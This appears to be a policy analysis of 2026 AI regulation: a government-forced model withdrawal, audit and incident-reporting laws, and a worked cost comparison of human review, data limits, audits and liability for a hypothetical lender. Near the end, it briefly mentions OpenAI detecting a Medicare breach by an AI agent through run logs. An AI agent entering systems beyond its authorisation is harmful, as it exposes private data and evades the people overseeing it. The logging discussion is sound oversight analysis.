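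The American government's most forceful intervention of 2026 came on June 12, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Lawfare describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to new models, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

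This was far stronger and faster than any audit law. A developer that loses its best products for 19 days loses revenue and customers, so it has a strong reason to avoid a repeat. But no standing rule told developers in advance what would lead to a withdrawal or how to get a model back. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies and the government met in August to settle a new voluntary framework, which the government kept private. Developers that were not at the meeting would find the framework hard to follow because they cannot read it.

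The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the arrangement amounts to a licensing regime without explicit authority from Congress, and fears that Trump could use it to punish enemies. The precedent should worry even people who trust this administration, because no one can tell a safety decision from a political one when the criteria are secret. But a government that discovers an immediate danger cannot wait for Congress. A law could allow emergency withdrawals while requiring the government to publish its reasons, as far as security permits, and justify them to a court within days.

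The withdrawal may also explain why companies would keep promises that carry no penalty. The accord's signatories saw the government remove two models and may suspect that it could act again if they ignored its task force. If so, they would be responding to the government's power, and the accord's success would be poor evidence that self-policing works. Congress could replace this informal pressure with published duties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, would establish federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.

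### What to look for in 2027

New York City is a useful test case because it is changing how it enforces Local Law 144 while the law remains in place. Researchers could check the same 391 employers again. If many more have posted audits, lack of staff and attention was probably the main obstacle. If the number has barely changed after a year of active enforcement, the city should stop letting employers decide privately whether the law covers them. It could require every large employer to declare which tools it uses and why any of them fall outside the law, since a false declaration would be much easier to prove than a missing audit.

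In Colorado, researchers could find employers that use scoring tools and count how many rejected candidates receive an explanation within 30 days. The number of fines would be a weaker measure, since a year without fines could mean that everyone complied or that nobody checked. The EU's high-risk rules and Illinois's audits start too late to provide evidence in 2027.

Meeting the White House accord's deadlines would be only weak evidence that it works. By February, each company should be able to name its auditor and describe what the auditor may examine. Stronger evidence would be an auditor reporting a serious weakness and a company delaying a profitable model to fix it. If all six companies meet every deadline and receive only favourable reports, but outsiders keep discovering incidents, the commitments will have failed.

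Incident reports may allow the most direct comparison. The RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents to New York State takes effect on January 1, while the federal task force is building its own reporting system without a stated penalty. Some incidents should fall under both. Investigators could then compare how soon a company reported the same incident to each government and how much it disclosed. If the federal reports were as prompt and complete, the legal duty would have added little. If companies reported promptly to New York but late to Washington, that would be good evidence that the legal duty mattered.

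## What each remedy costs and what it makes designers change

Even an enforceable rule can be a poor one if it costs a lot and corrects few mistakes. Published cost estimates cover different laws and count different things, so the four remedies are easier to compare first on one hypothetical case.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a lender uses a scoring tool and refuses 20,000 of 100,000 loan applicants a year. Of these refusals, 3,000 are wrong because the applicants would have repaid. Reviewers take 15 minutes a file and reverse 40% of the wrong refusals they see. If the lender reviews only the refusals that applicants appeal, it reviews 600 wrong ones and 1,400 correct ones.

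| Remedy | What the lender spends | Effect in a year | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every refusal | 5,000 hours | Corrects 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Review of appeals | 500 hours | Corrects 240 | 2,760 |
| Dropping one data field | Retraining and testing | Prevents 1,000, causes 400 | 2,400 |
| Audit of 500 random refusals | The auditor's fee | Corrects none by itself | 3,000 |
| Liability that prompts a repair | $300,000 | Prevents 1,000 | 2,000 |

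Appeals correct twice as many errors per hour as full review, because 30% of people who appeal were wrongly refused, compared with 15% of everyone refused. But 2,400 wrongly refused people never appeal. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) used a wage of $42.67 an hour for compliance officers when it estimated the cost of its rules. At that wage, each correction costs about $178 with full review and $89 with appeals.

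These results depend heavily on the 40% success rate, and real reviewers' accuracy varies widely. The calculation also assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct refusal. If they overturned 5% of the correct refusals they reviewed, full review would add 850 loans that the tool was right to refuse, while appeals would add 70.

Dropping the data field takes no reviewers' time and helps people who would never have appealed. But the 400 new errors affect people the old tool would have accepted. Dropping a field that predicted repayment well might instead have prevented 400 errors and caused 1,000, so the lender has to test the tool with and without the field.

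The auditor finds 75 wrong refusals in the sample of 500, an error rate of 15%, give or take 3 percentage points. This assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong refusal. An auditor who caught only 40% of them, as the reviewers do, would find 30 and report an error rate of 6%. The sample is also too small to estimate error rates for minorities precisely. If 50 of the files came from one ethnic group, the margin of error for that group would be about 10 percentage points.

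Under liability rules, a lender decides whether to prevent errors by comparing the cost of a repair with the awards it expects to pay. If each wrong refusal has a 2% chance of leading to a $20,000 award, each one costs the lender $400 on average. A $300,000 repair that prevents 1,000 errors then saves $400,000 in expected awards, so it is worth making. If the chance is 1%, the repair saves only $200,000, and the lender is better off paying the awards. The lender breaks even at 1.5%, so a small rise in the chance that people learn of an error and sue can change its decision.

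That calculation covers one year and doesn't include the profit on the extra loans. If the repair lasts a second year, or if each of the 1,000 loans earns more than $100, the repair is worth making even at 1%. It also doesn't include the applicants' losses. If a wrong refusal costs an applicant $1,000 because the next lender charges more interest, the 1,000 errors cost applicants $1 million, but at a 1% chance of an award the lender still has too little reason to spend $300,000 to prevent them.

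### The EU's estimates for the AI Act

The European Commission estimated in its *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* that a business would spend €6,000 to €7,000 once and €5,000 to €8,000 a year to meet the AI Act's requirements for one high-risk system. Verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Auditing the company's quality management system (its procedures for controlling how it designs and tests products) would cost €1,000 to €2,000 a day.

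These sums would not pay for much human review. If a company spent the whole annual amount on reviewers at €40 an hour, it would get 125 to 200 hours, enough to review 500 to 800 of the invented lender's 20,000 refusals. The Commission's cost table has a column for citizens and consumers, but the column is empty. The table therefore omits the cost of a wrong decision to the person refused, and any reduction in that cost under the Act.

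The Commission's own background study, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Devenyi, Georgiev and de Pierrefeu, 2021), put the cost of compliance higher, at about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it, according to a summary by DataGuidance. The gap may partly reflect how much the Commission expected companies to be doing already, since work they would do anyway adds nothing to the cost of a law. The Commission described the requirements as "already state-of-the-art for many diligent business operators".

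The same reasoning led to a dispute about small firms. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, said a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product that needed a quality management system. Its analyst Ben Mueller included the cost of setting up the system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said they had left this cost out because most companies that make AI already have such a system. An EU official told Tech Monitor that the €400,000 claim was false and confused the impact assessment with the background study. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that helped write the background study, also called the figure too high.

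Both sides may be right about different companies. An established medical device manufacturer already has a quality management system, but a start-up with ten employees probably has to build one. An average across all companies doesn't show this difference.

The total cost to the economy also depends on how many systems count as high-risk. The Commission assumed 10%. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, questioned this assumption in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* because the Act defines high-risk systems broadly. The Center for Data Innovation had treated sectors worth €3.4 trillion as high-risk. CEPS replied that the Act covers only particular uses within a sector, such as assessing students in education.

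### California's estimates for automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency published a more detailed estimate in 2024, putting the first-year cost of a package of new rules at $3.5 billion. Cybersecurity audits accounted for about $2 billion of this and the rules on automated decisions for $835 million. For the rules on automated decisions, the agency assumed that each business would need 240 to 360 hours of a software developer's time, at a cost of $21,874 to $32,810. It did not know how many businesses used automated decision systems, so it averaged three scenarios, in which 25%, 50% and 100% of the 52,326 businesses covered by the state's privacy law used them.

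The regulator's estimate has no separate amount for the people who hear appeals. The hypothetical lender would need 500 hours a year for appeals, more than the regulator allowed for the whole first year of compliance. The regulator also put no value on data that businesses would have to stop using after a risk assessment, because it reasoned that any use whose risks outweighed its benefits was already unlawful.

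CalChamber (2024), the state's Chamber of Commerce, called the estimate "seriously understated". It objected, fairly, that the figures covered only wages and payments to contractors, and left out the effects of consumers or businesses changing their behaviour, such as many customers opting out. CalChamber also said that the regulator had counted too few businesses. The regulator thought it had probably counted too many, because it had assumed that even very small firms in some industries handled the data of 100,000 people.

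The regulator then narrowed the rules, and its ten-year cost estimate for the whole package fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the rules on automated decisions account for 9% of the total, or $448 million, and apply to 5,233 firms, which is about $86,000 per firm over ten years. Much of the saving on automated decisions comes from excluding systems whose output a competent person considers before deciding. The estimate leaves out the wages of people companies hire to qualify for this exclusion.

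The regulator expects the package to bring $282 billion in benefits over the same ten years. All of this would come from cybercrime prevented by the cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, so the estimate can't be used to judge whether the rules on automated decisions are worth their cost. It also looks too high, even allowing for unreported losses and growth in cybercrime. The regulator expects a benefit of $111 billion in 2037 alone, about fifty times the $2.2 billion in cybercrime losses that Californians reported to the FBI in 2023.

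For audits, California's 2024 estimate is useful mainly as an official price for a compulsory check. The estimated cost of a cybersecurity audit was $56,250 for a business with less than $100 million in revenue, $150,000 for one with up to $1 billion, and $362,500 for a larger one. Later audits would cost 15% to 30% as much as the first. AI auditors mostly lack the established standards that cybersecurity auditors follow, so an AI audit of similar depth might take longer. Brundage and colleagues guess that even the lightest audit of a frontier developer would cost at least $300,000.

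### Objections to Colorado's rules

Colorado has no comparable estimate. In October, Crenshaw complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the state's Department of Law had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. The Chamber wants the department to publish one and to give companies at least twelve months to comply after the rules are final. Without an analysis, neither the department nor its critics can show whether the benefits justify the work of complying.

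CCIA's *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026) warns that the duty to notify people could cover routine matters such as shift assignments. Each notice carries a right to request review, so trivial requests could crowd out serious ones. Some companies might return to manual systems. CCIA gives no figures, but its concern about shift assignments is sensible. For refusals of loans or jobs, the cost depends mostly on how many people appeal and how long each review takes. At 15 minutes each, the lender's 2,000 appeals take about a quarter of one employee's year. A review that meets Colorado's standards, which call for primary evidence and written reasons, could easily take two hours, and the same appeals would occupy two full-time employees.

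The Chamber's objection to the rules on data sources is more technical. Colorado's October draft requires companies to name each source of the personal data behind a decision, including data brokers, and presumes that they know where their vendors got it. Crenshaw says this may be impossible for companies that make many decisions, and would rather they disclose categories such as "public records". California's regulator assumed that a developer could add sources to a company's database in 40 hours, for about $3,600, and that 35% of businesses already kept such records. But California's rule covered only the company that supplied the data, while Colorado's draft also covers the broker's own sources, which are harder to trace.

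A category would also be of little use to the person refused. A tenant whose file contains somebody else's eviction needs to know which database to correct, or the next landlord will see the same mistake. The state could reduce the cost by making brokers pass on the name of the original source with each record, since they are best placed to know it. The stricter rules that EPIC wants would probably raise costs for companies but could lower them for the people they refuse.

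### What designers have to build

Human review requires designers to change what the reviewer sees. The Dutch caseworkers had only a score, so a better screen would show the data and main reasons behind it, along with any evidence the applicant has added. It could also hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion. The system needs a way to suspend a decision during an appeal, and a log of what the reviewer examined and why they agreed or disagreed.

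Data limits affect the design earlier, because engineers have to attach a purpose and a deletion date to each field when they collect it. They also have to block other teams from using the data for something else. If people can opt out, as under California's rules, the company needs another way to decide their cases, which can be expensive if it has dismissed the staff who used to decide them.

An auditor needs a copy of the system that can be tested on realistic data without risk to real customers. The company also has to keep old versions, because testing the current model reveals little about a refusal by an earlier one. Frontier developers would have to give auditors more access. Anthropic's proposed framework of June 2026 would give evaluators its most capable models and an unredacted copy of its latest risk report, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

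Liability gives designers a reason to make results traceable to the component, version or piece of data that caused them. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) warns that companies may need explanations of individual decisions and records of data sources that their vendors do not currently provide. SIFMA wants Colorado to require vendors to supply these, along with version records, while the company that makes the decision stays responsible to the customer. This division of work is reasonable because a bank cannot reconstruct the history of a model it did not build.

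Several of these investments serve more than one remedy:

| Investment | Human review | Data limits | Audits | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of each decision's data, score and reasons | Shows reviewers what to check | Conflicts, because it retains personal data | Lets auditors look for patterns | Provides evidence for a claim |
| List of data fields with their sources and purposes | Helps reviewers trace a wrong entry | Shows what to delete | Reveals possible substitutes for ethnicity | Identifies the supplier of faulty data |
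| Archive of model versions | Lets reviewers reproduce a malfunction | Little effect, unless a model has memorised personal data | Lets auditors rerun old decisions | Shows which version caused the harm |
| Test cases with known answers | Measures how many errors reviewers catch | Shows whether a field is necessary | Gives auditors a starting point | Helps to prove that a company took care |

The list of data fields is probably the best place to start, because it is cheap and supports all four remedies. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to show customers all the data AI used to refuse them and let them correct mistakes, which banks can't do without knowing what data they hold. However, an industry expert told California's regulator that some companies had made such lists to comply with the law and later used them for marketing.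 The expert considered this a benefit, but data limits are supposed to prevent this kind of reuse.

### When remedies conflict

The most serious conflict is between keeping records and deleting data. A reviewer or a court can reconstruct a refusal only from a log that contains much of the applicant's personal information. The lender would hold 300,000 files that thieves could steal if it kept every applicant's full file for three years, but if it deleted them at once, nobody could prove that it had treated people unfairly.

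A privacy right can lead a business to destroy evidence. Under an early draft of California's rules, if a person opted out after a system had begun to process their data, the business could no longer use or keep the information already processed. The regulator later deleted the sentence stating this duty, but only because it thought the rest of the rule already implied it. Someone who opts out because they suspect discrimination may therefore cause the business to delete the records that would have shown it.

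The lender could keep full files for 90 days, while people can still appeal, and keep a random sample of 2,000 applications a year for auditors. It would then hold about 31,000 full files at any time, roughly a tenth as many. For everyone else, it could keep the model version, the score and the main reasons under a code instead of a name. The sample has to include approved applicants so auditors can compare how often the tool refuses different groups.

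A person who sued after two years would usually find only the coded summary. The lender could avoid this by giving each refused applicant a digitally signed copy of their own record. Applicants could then keep the evidence for as long as they wanted, and the lender could delete its copy. This would not help people who lose the file, but the lender would have much less reason to store everyone's data for years.

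AI agents create a larger version of the same problem. OpenAI could not have found the Medicare breach without logs of past agent runs. But the logs of agents that work for customers can contain private messages and documents. A developer could keep a full list of the systems an agent entered and the commands it ran, but delete the text of customers' files much sooner. Investigators would lose some context but could still detect a break-in.

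Explanations can conflict with security. Crenshaw and SIFMA fear that if lenders disclose exact scores, fraudsters will learn how to get around their models. This risk is real for fraud detection but smaller for a loan refusal based on income and debts. A lender can tell an applicant that high debts caused the refusal and show the exact score only to the reviewer and auditor.

### The burden on small firms

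Most design work costs about the same however many decisions a system makes. If compliance costs $32,810, the top of California's 2024 range, the hypothetical lender with 20,000 refusals pays $1.64 per refusal, while a lender with 1,000 pays about $33 per refusal. Reviewers' hours, however, depend on the number of appeals, so a company with few appeals needs few hours.

Official figures show the same pattern. California's final estimate puts the ongoing cost of the whole package at $15,831 a year for a small business, about 80% of the $19,750 for a typical one. At the 2024 prices, a business with $28 million in revenue would also spend a larger share of it on a cybersecurity audit (0.2%) than one with $1 billion (less than 0.04%). The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that between 6,915 and 27,659 of the affected businesses are small,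 so the total burden on them is largely unknown.

The cost of an audit is much less of a problem for frontier developers. Illinois requires audits only from the largest of them, and even a $600,000 audit would cost such a company at most about 0.1% of its revenue.

California and Colorado treat small firms differently. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, California's rules apply only to businesses that have more than about $28 million in revenue, handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or get more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data. Colorado has no such threshold and includes nonprofits, but the state considers a firm's size and capacity when judging whether a human review is commercially reasonable. California's approach is simpler for small landlords, who can ignore the rules, but Colorado's is fairer to tenants, because losing a home does them the same harm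 whatever the landlord's size.

Vendors could make Colorado's approach more affordable. A company that sells one scoring tool to 100 small lenders can build the reviewer's screen, the version archive and the explanations once. If it also paid $150,000 for an audit and split the cost equally among the lenders, each would pay $1,500. The audit would cover the tool as sold, so a lender that changed the cut-off score or added its own data would still have to test the results for its own applicants.
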